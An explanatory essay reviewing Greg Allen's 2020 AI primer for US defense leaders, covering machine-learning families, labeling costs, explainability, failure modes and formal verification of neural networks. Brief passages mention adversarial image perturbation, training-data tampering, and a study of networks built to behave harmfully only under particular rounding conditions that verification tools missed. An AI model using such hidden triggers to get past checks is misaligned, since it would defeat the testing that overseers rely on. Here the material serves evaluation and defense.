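# "Understanding AI Technology": Greg Allen's 2020 AI primer for US defense leaders

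## The primer, its author and its readers

*Understanding AI Technology* is a 20-page introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for people in the US Department of Defense (DoD) without technical training. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from data. It has seven figures and no mathematics or computer code. Gregory C. Allen wrote it as chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the DoD's central office for AI. In the subtitle, Allen addresses "non-technical managers, officers, and executives". The JAIC published the guide with only the month, April 2020, on its title page; the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, lists it under 24 April.

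Allen wants to help the many officials throughout the DoD who, he writes, have to make decisions about AI before they understand the basics of the technology. Such an official might have to approve a contract for software that finds vehicles in satellite images without knowing what the software needs in order to work or what makes it fail. Allen spends little effort persuading these readers that AI matters, because he thinks nearly all of them already believe it. But he thinks many of them can't give simple and accurate answers to basic questions about it.

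Allen lists seven questions: what AI is; how it works; why it is important now; what the types of machine learning are and how they differ; what neural networks and deep learning are (algorithms loosely inspired by brain cells, and the many-layered version of them); how people build and operate AI systems; and what limits and risks come with using them. He spends about five pages on the types of machine learning and about one on the limits and risks. He asks the last two questions about AI systems in general but answers them only for machine learning. This is defensible, since he expects that a person or company claiming to "use AI" most likely means machine learning.

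### How much is enough

Allen's central claim is that leaders need to learn only a little about AI. He writes that readers need no advanced mathematics or programming language, and that the guide will cover "everything that the vast majority of DoD leaders need to know". He returns to this claim twice, each time with a different scope. Midway through, he says a good understanding of the four families of machine learning is sufficient for the vast majority of DoD employees, including senior non-technical leaders. In the conclusion, he claims only that his concepts are adequate for most senior leaders to understand what adopting and using AI would require.

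The version in the conclusion is much easier to defend than the opening one, which seems to also cover judging whether a particular system is fit for use. A person can understand what it takes to adopt AI and still be a poor judge of that. Allen says in the summary that the technical details of deep learning matter less for people who are neither engineers nor directly overseeing the purchase of these systems. But some non-technical managers, who are part of the audience named in the subtitle, do oversee such purchases and may need more than the guide gives them.

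Allen offers no evidence for any version of the claim, such as a trial with readers or a survey of the decisions that leaders face. This is understandable in a short introduction, but it leaves the claim as a hypothesis. The claim would be false if many leaders who had mastered all 20 pages still made bad decisions because they didn't know something Allen left out.

### The office and the author

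The DoD created the JAIC in June 2018 to speed up its use of AI. The JAIC described itself as the official focal point of the DoD's AI strategy in the mission statement that accompanied *How the U.S. military thinks about AI*, Practical AI's January 2020 podcast interview with Allen. The deputy secretary of defense created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, effective 1 February 2022, in the DoD's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*. By June 2022, the officer's organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), had absorbed the JAIC.

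On 13 November 2026 the DoD, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved the office's public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts soon urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as the CDAO used to do. The laboratory's listing for the primer gives an address on the JAIC's old site; the Internet Archive also holds a copy.

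Allen came to AI through business and policy. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Allen (2025) described his main professional background as corporate strategy in technology industries. He worked on market strategy at the space company Blue Origin, according to GovExec's *Gregory C. Allen*, and then wrote about AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. After three years at the JAIC, he moved in April 2022 to another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS 2022). There he became best known for his work on US controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He announced his departure in April 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and now runs Decision Tree Research, a firm he founded to study the geopolitics of strategic technologies,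 according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*.

### What stands behind the text

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, wrote the foreword. He had previously worked on Project Maven, a DoD effort to use software to analyze video from drones and other surveillance aircraft. Shanahan wishes he had had Allen's guide in late 2016, when that work began. He says his knowledge of AI at the time could barely fill the first few lines of a notebook page, and he still considers himself something of a novice.

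This is good evidence that the problem was real, since one of the officers responsible for an early and important military AI project started it without knowing the basics. It is much weaker evidence that the guide solves the problem. By 2020 Shanahan had already learned the subject without such a guide, so he could only guess how much 20 pages would have helped him at the start, and he was praising his own staff's work.

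Allen also thanks seven people for reviewing drafts. Six came from outside the JAIC:

- Jeff Alstott of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community
- Steven L. Brunton of the University of Washington
- Matthew Daniels of Georgetown University
- Ed Felten of Princeton University
- Rob Jasper of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which may explain why the laboratory lists the guide
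- John Launchbury of the company Galois, formerly of DARPA, the DoD's advanced research agency

The seventh, Major Nate Bastian of the US Army, worked at the JAIC. Launchbury's influence may go beyond comments on a draft. Allen's basic division of AI, between rules that people write by hand and rules that software derives from data, comes from DARPA, and his reading list begins with an essay by Launchbury on DARPA's view of AI. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse the primer, and Allen does not suggest that they did.

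According to a disclaimer below the acknowledgments, the views in the primer are Allen's alone and do not necessarily reflect the position of the DoD or the government. The primer is therefore not DoD policy, and nobody in the department has to follow it. But a busy reader could understandably take it as official, because the JAIC's name is on the title page and a three-star general recommends it on the next page.

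### Two earlier calls for the same thing

Allen was not the first to notice the gap. In August 2018, when the JAIC was about two months old, Trent and Lathrop (2018), in *A Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Military Leaders*, wrote that AI was increasingly popular but that military leaders did not understand it deeply. Stoney Trent was an Army colonel who was then leading the work of setting up the JAIC. Scott Lathrop, a computer scientist, had led research and development at US Cyber Command. Their article grew out of many conversations with senior leaders, so it rests on a wider base than Shanahan's memory of his own ignorance. They worried that people with something to gain would oversell AI to the government, and that badly conceived projects would fail spectacularly. They asked that leaders become conversant enough with AI to invest in it and use it wisely. (In a note on Project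 Maven they cite a 2017 article by Allen.)

Trent and Lathrop also expected more of their readers than Allen does. They distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and describe how a neural network adjusts the weights on its inputs until it produces the correct answer. Allen leaves out nearly all of this, and calls a detailed understanding of neural networks "overkill and a distraction" for most senior leaders. His primer is easier to finish as a result, but it also leaves out some useful guidance. Trent and Lathrop insist that a person is responsible for even a so-called fully autonomous system, and that its users must know the conditions it can handle and get enough feedback to notice when it is about to leave those conditions. Allen tells readers that training data must closely match the conditions of use and that operators should know how these systems fail, but he says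 little about what an operator should do, or be able to see, while a system is going wrong.

In *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* (2019), a year after Trent and Lathrop, the Defense Innovation Board described the same gap as a problem of organization. The Board, a panel of outside advisers to the DoD, expected people and organization to give the department more trouble than the technology. One of its six recommendations was a department-wide strategy for AI education, in several tiers, for which the secretary of defense would hold each part of the department accountable. The Board wanted each audience to have a suitable level of AI literacy, meaning enough understanding of how AI works and fails to make sound decisions about it. The DoD issued an education strategy in 2020, some months after Allen's guide.

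The Board's paper includes a table of the seven kinds of worker that an AI-ready agency needs. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, developed the table with the Board and the JAIC. Two of the seven kinds are non-technical leaders, either tactical (such as a squadron commander or a program manager) or strategic (such as the head of a regional command). For both, the table includes the open question "How much do they need to know?" Allen's "vast majority" claim amounts to an answer, although he cites neither the Board nor Trent and Lathrop. His answer is the same for everybody, whereas in the table tactical leaders need to understand where failures and errors come from in a particular use, and strategic leaders need the basics and ethics of the whole life of an AI system and some knowledge of how people develop software.

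The Defense Innovation Board and Allen also differ on how leaders should recognize problems that suit AI. The Board wanted leaders to distinguish well-structured problems, in which AI can detect the structure, from problems that are hard to analyze quantitatively because they depend on social context and value judgments. Allen agrees that AI does not fit every problem, but the questions he gives program managers are almost all about data: how much they have, how accurate it is, and whether it represents the conditions of use. A plan to have software choose which officers to promote might, with some work, satisfy Allen's questions, because the DoD has decades of personnel records. It would be much harder to justify under the Board's distinction, because what makes a good general is partly a matter of values. Allen did, however, write a lesson on this material, which the Board had only recommended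 that someone teach.

### Algorithm, training data, label, model

The lesson depends on four terms, which Allen's example of cats and dogs can define. To build software that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a developer collects thousands of them as *training data*. A person gives each photograph a *label*, the correct answer "cat" or "dog". The developer then runs an *algorithm*, a step-by-step procedure written by people. Typically, the algorithm produces an answer for each photograph, compares it with the label, and adjusts a large set of numbers so that wrong answers become rarer. The final numbers and the instructions for applying them make up the *model*, which can label a new photograph "cat" or "dog" without a person's help.

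People often say "the algorithm" when they mean the model, but the difference matters to managers. An algorithm trained on labeled photographs of cats produces one model, and the same algorithm trained on trucks and tanks produces another that is no use for cats. A buyer who knows only which algorithm a product uses therefore knows rather little about what it can do. Allen adds that nearly all of the best algorithms are freely available worldwide, and concludes that having enough of the right data tends to be the deciding factor. The labels also need to be accurate, because a model trained on photographs of foxes repeatedly labeled as dogs will probably make the same mistake.

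Allen also uses "algorithm" in a wider sense. He applies the word to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers typed in rules for strong play that human experts had given them, so the algorithm itself contains those rules. In the cat and dog case, people wrote only a procedure for finding rules and never described what a cat looks like.

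## What the primer means by AI and machine learning

Allen defines AI by what a machine can do, whatever technique it uses. He takes his definition from the Department of Defense's AI strategy, which defines AI as a machine's capacity to do work that would "normally require human intelligence". This covers both Deep Blue, whose rules people wrote, and the cat-and-dog model, whose rules an algorithm derived. The department's summary of its 2018 strategy also gives examples of such tasks, including recognizing patterns, learning from experience and making predictions. Allen omits the examples, which don't narrow the definition but would have led readers to think of machine learning, because he first wants to show how much else the term includes.

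### A definition wide enough for autopilots

Under this definition, AI is about as old as the electronic computer. Allen counts aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and signal processing as AI, and says the DoD and its partners have built and operated thousands of such systems over eight decades. He calls them feedback control systems, which use human-written rules to turn sensor measurements into outputs. The definition also covers tax preparation software, which its makers sold as AI with great success in the 1980s, though hardly anyone calls it that now.

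A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heating when the reading falls below a set value, so it fits Allen's description of a feedback control system exactly. It is less clear whether it fits the DoD definition. Somebody once had to watch the thermometer and tend the furnace, but this took little intelligence, and machines have normally done it for generations. The second doubt also applies to the autopilot, because machines now normally do the work of holding a heading, which used to take a trained pilot.

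"Normally" therefore has to mean something like "before machines could do it". Otherwise a task would drop out of the definition as soon as machines did it well, and AI would include only what machines do rarely or badly. Allen notices this drift in everyday speech, where people call a technology AI while it is new and exciting, and "merely 'software'" once they are used to it. He sensibly tells readers that old technology can still be AI, but he doesn't mention that "normally" in his own definition could encourage the habit he warns against. His reading probably also makes a pocket calculator AI, since long division used to require a person with some schooling.

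In law, a technology's age can count against classifying it as AI. The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI, which the European Commission explains in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission excludes software that only follows rules that people have written, and it treats many years of established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing.

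DoD offices did not agree on a definition of AI either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organization CNA, Ilachinski (2020) collected their definitions. The Army's AI task force required a system to learn on its own by machine learning, so its definition excluded autopilots that Allen counted as AI. An official counting the DoD's AI programs could therefore have reported very different totals, depending on whose definition they used. In June 2020, the DoD's inspector general recommended that the JAIC settle on a standard definition and find a way to track AI programs accurately.

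### Rules written by people and rules derived from data

For someone who has to approve a contract, knowing how a system got its rules is more useful than knowing whether it deserves the name AI. Allen calls software whose rules people wrote a *handcrafted knowledge system*. Launchbury, writing for DARPA, contrasted such systems with machine learning in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

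Launchbury explains that written rules are good at working through the facts of a particular case, such as a tax return, but bad at perception, which is a reason to give them up. In 2004, DARPA challenged teams to build cars that could drive themselves 150 miles through the desert, and no car got further than eight miles. The cars' vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a rock or a shadow. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury says the big change was that the teams had started using machine learning. People can tell a shadow from a rock at once, but they find it very hard to write down how the two differ. Even where experts can state their rules, the work is costly and slow, as Highnam (2019) told the Senate on behalf of DARPA.

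Launchbury described three waves of AI. The third, still a research goal in 2017, would consist of systems that can learn from one or two examples and build models to explain what they perceive. Allen reasonably leaves it out of a practical guide. But he also leaves out Launchbury's argument that neither handcrafted knowledge nor machine learning would be enough alone and that developers would have to combine them, so a reader may assume that every system is one type or the other.

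Allen describes handcrafted systems as very long lists of rules that give an output for each input. Deep Blue does not fit this description neatly. In the body of the primer, he says that grandmasters helped IBM's engineers turn their expertise into tens of thousands of rules, but in his summary he also mentions that the program considered many possible moves and countermoves.

The summary is much closer to the truth. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they helped to build. It had 480 chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. It had no list of the right move for every position. Given three minutes, it typically looked about 12 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately), followed some lines much further, and scored the resulting positions. The experts' knowledge came in mainly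 through the score. The chips recognized about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn. Each pattern had a value, and the score was essentially the sum of these values.

So the builders' count is well below Allen's figure of tens of thousands. Many of the settings behind the patterns held two or more numbers, and a generous count of those numbers might come closer to his figure. But such numbers, like one that gives a rook a few extra points, are not rules about which move to play.

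Deep Blue's team created or tuned the large majority of its patterns and values by hand, but some of its knowledge also came from data. They then found with a training tool that their values for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low, and raised those values before the match. For openings they had not prepared, they used a database of 700,000 games to give bonuses to moves that strong players had often chosen.

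If Deep Blue has to go in one category, it still belongs with the handcrafted systems. But a manager who thinks of it as a list of rules could conclude that the way to improve such a system is simply to interview more experts. Expert knowledge did matter. After losing to Garry Kasparov in 1996, the team spent most of its time before the rematch on the scoring. It also more than doubled the number of chips, and Campbell and colleagues credit no single factor with the victory. (A chess program that searches and scores positions by fixed rules is one of the European Commission's examples of software that may fall outside the legal definition, so Allen's best-known example of AI might not count as AI in Europe.)

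Allen gives four reasons why machine learning became practical in the decade before 2020: much larger datasets, cheaper computing power, better algorithms, and free code and tools that let developers avoid starting from scratch. On computing, he says that around 2010 developers found effective ways to run machine learning on graphics chips designed for video games, which can make training 10 to 20 times faster.

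### The four families of machine learning

Allen sorts machine learning algorithms into four families by the training data they need, and above all by whether the data have labels.

*Supervised learning* needs a label for every training example, like the photographs marked "cat" or "dog". A label can also be a number, such as the drag of a given wing shape. Labels can come from paid workers or from customers, who label an online shop's data when they buy or ignore the products it recommends.

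*Unsupervised learning* needs examples but no labels. Given the same photographs without labels, the algorithm sorts them into groups by similarity. The groups might be cats and dogs, but they might also be photographs with a blue sky and photographs with a wooden floor, because nobody has specified which similarities matter.

Allen uses financial fraud to show why anyone would accept this unpredictability. A supervised algorithm trained on labeled records of past fraud can find new cases that resemble the old ones. There are no such records for a new method of fraud, but an unsupervised algorithm may still pick out the unusual pattern of payments. Somebody then has to investigate, because unusual payments can also be legitimate, such as those of a sailor whose ship has just reached a foreign port.

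*Semi-supervised learning* needs a small set of labeled examples and a large set of unlabeled ones. Allen says little about how it works, except that it mixes the strengths and weaknesses of supervised and unsupervised learning. In the simplest version, a developer might label 200 of 20,000 photographs and have the algorithm extend those labels to similar photographs among the rest.

*Reinforcement learning* can start without a dataset. A program, called an agent, collects its own data by acting in a real or simulated environment, and it receives a reward when it meets certain conditions. From this it learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that brings as much reward as possible over time. This is difficult because rewards often carry little information. If an agent wins a game of chess after 40 moves, the win implies that some of the moves were good, but not which ones.

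These boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Ilachinski treats reinforcement learning as a form of semi-supervised learning, because the agent gets some feedback but not the correct answer. The European Commission treats it separately and does not mention semi-supervised learning. For a manager, the names matter less than whether someone will have to provide labels, examples without labels, or a safe place for an agent to practice.

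### What 5,000 labels cost

Labels are often the expensive part. Allen cites a common rule of thumb that an image classifier needs at least 5,000 labeled examples of each category to perform decently. The rule is probably most useful for estimating labeling work, though Allen doesn't make such an estimate. An office that wants software to distinguish 12 types of vehicle in satellite images would need at least 60,000 labels. At 30 seconds each, that is 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Having a second person label every image to catch mistakes would double the hours.

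He doesn't say where the rule comes from. It closely resembles one in *Deep Learning*, a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville that is on his reading list. According to a reader's online notes on the textbook, *Chapter 1*, the rough rule for 2016 was that a model needed around 5,000 labeled examples per category for acceptable performance, and at least 10 million in the whole dataset to match or exceed human performance. Allen unfortunately omits the second number, even though he also tells readers that a well-trained model can perform at or above human level. At 30 seconds each, 10 million labels would take about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years of one person's work.

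The rule can also be far too pessimistic. It applies best to a model trained from scratch, and developers often start from a model already trained on other images. Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, wrote from experience that such a model can usually learn a new category from as few as ten or twenty examples, if the new images are of a similar kind. With 20 examples for each of the 12 vehicle types, the labeling would take two hours instead of 500. But Warden cautions that a model trained on ordinary photographs will probably adapt less well to satellite photographs, or at least need many more of them. The office in the example should therefore expect labeling to take between two hours and 500, and label a small batch first to narrow the estimate. Allen mentions that developers can sometimes reuse an existing model entirely, but not that adapting one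 can reduce the number of labels they need.

### The AlphaGo figure

Reinforcement learning avoids the cost of labeling data if the agent can practice in a simulation. Allen's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He writes that it played more than 4.9 million games against itself in three days, "one full game every nineteen seconds". These figures contradict each other, because a program that finished one game every 19 seconds would play only about 13,600 games in three days. Allen evidently inverted the ratio, since 4.9 million games in three days is about 19 games every second.

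The total is right. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports 4.9 million games in about three days, with roughly 0.4 seconds of thinking time per move. At that speed a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once.

The mistake weakens Allen's argument. He says a game of Go between people takes about an hour. At that rate, 4.9 million games played one after another would take about 560 years. Simulation gave the program about 360 times as much practice as his figure of 19 seconds implies.

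The system was AlphaGo Zero, a later program than the AlphaGo that became famous for beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The two learned from different data. Earlier versions first learned from human experts' moves through supervised learning, then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero knew only the rules and began by playing at random. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

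Even AlphaGo Zero mixes the categories. In each position, a search procedure designed by people looked ahead and picked promising moves. The program's neural network then learned to predict which moves the search would pick and who would win the game. The search's picks and the game results served as the correct answers, or labels, although no person had supplied them.

### Language models

Language models also learn from labels that nobody wrote, and on a much larger scale. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the sentence "The dog chased the cat", the training software can hide the last word, have the model predict it, and compare the prediction with "cat". Nearly every word can serve as the answer in this way, so a report of 1,000 words provides about 1,000 training examples and costs nothing to label. (In practice, the models predict *tokens*,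 which are words or pieces of words.)

This is called *self-supervised learning*, which Allen never mentions. The European Commission classes it as a subcategory of unsupervised learning because the data come without labels, but says that the system learns "in a supervised fashion" from labels it creates from the data. It would fit in the same place in Allen's scheme, but his account of unsupervised learning gives readers little reason to expect software that can draft a memo or write a program. He describes algorithms that sort data into groups, help developers explore their datasets, and perform less well than supervised learning in many applications. The omission was already visible in 2020, because OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model that learned in this way, in 2019.

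After training a model to predict, developers usually train it on examples that people have written, such as a question with a good answer. This is supervised learning, with the good answer as the label. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for those that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of whether a computer program works.

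Allen writes that two things matter most for managing a program: whether the system uses machine learning, and whether the algorithm needs labeled data. For a language model, the second answer changes during training, which needs no human labels at first, then needs them, and then needs rewards. An office that buys a finished model may not need its own training labels. To sort maintenance reports into 12 categories, for example, it can describe the categories in a written instruction, though it should still label some reports to check the results.

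The four families are still useful for asking whether a system's correct answers come from people, from the data, or from the results of an action. But a manager can no longer expect to find out which family a system uses and plan accordingly. Allen partly anticipated this when he wrote that one part of a product might use supervised learning and another part unsupervised learning. In a language model, however, the different kinds of learning adjust the same set of numbers, one after another.

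Written instructions also blur the line between handcrafted knowledge and machine learning. An office might instruct a language model never to include a patient's name in a summary. People wrote that rule, just as they wrote the rules in tax software. But tax software applies its rules exactly as coded, while a language model learned from data how to respond to instructions and may sometimes include the name anyway.

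Allen was more successful with his forecast about reinforcement learning. In 2020 it was much less common in real operations than supervised or unsupervised learning, and he reported that many researchers expected its use to grow significantly over the next decade. It has grown, mainly through a use he did not describe. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models, including those behind the leading chatbots. The European Commission also lists robot arms, content recommendations and autonomous vehicles among its applications, but doesn't show how common they are. The forecast looks weaker if it covers only agents that keep learning from rewards while they are at work, because developers normally finish this training before they release a model.

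Allen thought that reinforcement learning was hard to use outside games because the real world is less bounded than a game, it cannot run faster than normal time, and failure there has consequences. These reasons have held up better than his conclusion that the method generally suits only applications with a simulator that closely resembles the operational environment. A model that practices writing computer programs faces the obstacles he listed only in a mild form, because it can make thousands of attempts quickly and a failed attempt does little harm. A manager who applied the simulator test strictly in 2020 would have ruled out a tool for drafting text, since nobody has a faithful simulator of an office and its readers.

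Ilachinski strongly disagreed with Allen's claim to cover everything that most DoD leaders need to know, and argued that AI is too complex for short descriptions and simple diagrams. The primer doesn't explain self-supervised learning, which gives this objection some support. But Ilachinski's own, much longer paper lists supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning as the three ways machine learning can proceed, so length alone would not have helped. Allen could have filled most of the gap with one more paragraph on how labels can come from the data itself.

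## What the primer says leaders must know about failure and management

Allen credits neural networks with most of the recent progress in AI, but he advises most senior leaders to skip the details because of what those leaders are responsible for. He reasons that people in policy, applied research and operations have to care about whether a system is feasible, performs well and keeps working, and about the data this takes. Whether the system uses a neural network or another algorithm has few important consequences for how they run a program, because what he says about labels and the families of machine learning applies either way. His advice does not extend to engineers, developers and the DoD's technical leaders.

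The primer's account of what leaders are responsible for is hard to dispute. Its claim that the algorithm rarely matters to them is weaker, and Allen makes an exception to it.

### Neural networks and the exception

A neural network consists of many simple calculations arranged in layers. In a very common kind, described in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), each node multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, which is set during training, and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the node passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. For example, a node that receives 2 and 3, with weights of 1 and −1, gets a sum of −1 and passes on 0. Allen says that deep learning, which uses many layers, became practical around 2006.

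The exception is that neural networks tend to have low *explainability*, which is how well people can find out why a model gave a particular output. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an engine has run for more than 900 hours, and anyone can follow the path to an answer. A neural network's answer depends on thousands or billions of weights at once. Allen writes that even top experts find it very difficult to explain how a network arrived at a prediction.

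This matters to someone who must approve a system's use. Suppose a colonel has to choose between two programs that predict which helicopter engines will fail. In tests, a neural network is right 95% of the time and a decision tree 93%. The colonel's staff read the tree and find that it treats every engine from one depot as safe because that depot rarely reports faults, so they can correct the rule. The network may have learned the same bad rule, but the staff would discover it only if someone thought to test for it. The type of algorithm therefore affects what evidence the colonel should ask for, and perhaps which program to choose.

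The best reply on Allen's behalf is that the colonel needs to know that networks are hard to explain, but not how they work, and Allen makes that point in one paragraph. More technical knowledge would not remove the problem, since even experts can't explain the outputs. The colonel can instead demand stricter tests and restrict the system to uses where people can recognize a bad result. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, similarly argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that if the use is narrow enough, operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like.

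I think this reply succeeds for detailed knowledge of neural networks, but it doesn't show that the primer is enough for the colonel.

Allen names the problem without telling an approver what to require instead. Cropsey's remedy also has limits, because a person can check a label on a clear photograph at a glance but can't tell whether an engine prediction is right just by looking at it.

An approver may now also have to judge a vendor's explanations of a model. Researchers often explain a language model by training a second, simpler network to imitate part of it and identifying features that people can name. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested such explanations on five families of small language models. In one example, the strongest features for a request concerned cultivating a pathogen. When the request was reworded slightly with the same meaning,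 the strongest features concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

To measure this, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after a rewording, scoring the overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all the same). Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average score in the worst-affected layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of explanation. Some of this drop may reflect changes in the models' own behavior, since GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of these small rewordings. Even so, a plausible explanation is not enough reason to approve a system.

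### Accidents and attacks

Allen divides failures into accidents, which he calls safety failures, and attacks, which he calls security failures. He thinks perhaps the most common failure is training data that do not represent the variety of the real world. His example is a satellite image classifier that learned to recognize vehicles only from desert images. Its users should assume it will do worse on the same vehicles in grassland, a city or arctic tundra.

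An invented example shows how a test can miss this. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of desert images and 60% of tundra images. Its overall accuracy is 77.5% if the images are evenly split and 63.5% if nine in ten show tundra. A test that uses only desert images gives 95% regardless of the mix in operation. A leader who hears "95% accurate" should therefore ask what the test images showed.

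The Air Force has had a case much like this. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental program for recognizing missiles. It was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence score was still 90%. Unfortunately, Allen doesn't warn readers about confidence scores, and a leader might reasonably expect the score to drop when conditions change.

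Project Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time in snow, according to Bloomberg figures in an article on Nordot. Soldiers were correct 84% of the time. Snow may hide tanks, so the training data may not explain the whole drop.

Allen warns that a model's performance also tends to decline over time unless developers keep updating it with new data. The records that a system consults can go out of date too, and retraining an image classifier would not correct them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links a strike on a school to aging target databases and a missed note that the site was a school.

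Allen says very little about attacks. He tells managers, testers and operators to know how adversaries can make these systems fail, but gives no example. An opponent might alter an image slightly so that a network mislabels it, or tamper with the training data. Testing for such attacks requires a different method, because average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on inputs chosen to cause errors. If an opponent learns that the classifier is weak on tundra and moves its vehicles there, the relevant accuracy is at most 60%, not 77.5%.

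Allen adds that machine learning had no widely agreed standards for safety and reliability, and that researchers did not fully understand some of its failures. He sees promise in the five ethical principles for AI that the DoD adopted in February 2020 and in a new steering group on AI policy, though testers could not use either to determine how many tundra images are enough.

### Proofs about neural networks

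Allen goes too far when he writes that *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, was "not currently available" for machine learning systems. Three years earlier, Katz and colleagues had proved properties of 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, they proved that the software would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away.

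Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers every input in a stated range. Such a proof is difficult because each node in the network can pass on either its sum or zero. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 such nodes, which gives 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues made the problem manageable with a method that splits it into cases only when necessary.

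Many newer tools calculate the range within which each output must lie. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how that range can be too wide. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One node adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The output is the sum of the two results. A tool that treats the results as unrelated calculates that the output lies between −4 and 4. But the second input cancels out, so the output actually lies between −2 and 2. The tool could not prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does. Better tools track how the results are related or divide the inputs into smaller ranges, but this takes more memory and time.

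These methods were still of little use to most of Allen's readers in 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the first international competition for verification tools, held that year, used ACAS Xu and networks that recognize handwritten digits and small pictures. A program manager could not have ordered a proof that a satellite classifier would recognize trucks. Allen would have been right to say that formal verification was unavailable for most machine learning systems.

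The tools have since improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems. The 2026 problems included an image network with 138 million parameters (its weights and similar numbers), for which tools had to check the effect of changing anything from one pixel to all of them. But *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. On six image networks, the leading tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. Tools can also be wrong. The winner had one result that was incorrect or lacked the required evidence, and a new, unfinished tool had 955.

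Even a correct proof covers only the property that somebody specified. For image classifiers, that property is usually that small changes to a given picture's pixels won't change its label. The desert classifier could pass this check on every desert image and still fail on tundra. Proving that it works on tundra would require a precise description of all the ways a truck can look there, which nobody has.

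A network's output on a real computer can also differ from what the mathematics predicts. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave harmfully only under particular conditions of rounding or calculation order, and the verification tools they tested missed the behavior.

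Proofs about language models are still far from what an approver would want. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token inputs, too many to check one by one. A proof therefore needs a more structured set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, under very small changes to those parts' inputs. Ladner and Althoff say that verification tools do not yet scale to a full language model.

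AI can also write proofs that ordinary software meets its specification, but these proofs don't guarantee anything about the model that wrote them.

### Measures, work and operators

Allen's management advice depends less on the state of the technology. He tells organizations to start with a specific performance measure they want to improve, not with a wish to use AI. They then have to fit the model into their existing systems and, almost always, change how people work. If they don't, he expects them to get a tiny fraction of the possible gains, if any. He says many AI projects fail because managers set the wrong expectations, don't connect the model to older systems, or don't train the people who will operate it.

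Suppose analysts take ten minutes to search a satellite image, and a classifier cuts that to two. If their office still requires a second analyst to search every image without the classifier, the total time per image falls only from 20 minutes to 12. The office could detect this by measuring correct reports per hour of analysts' time, but not by measuring the classifier's accuracy.

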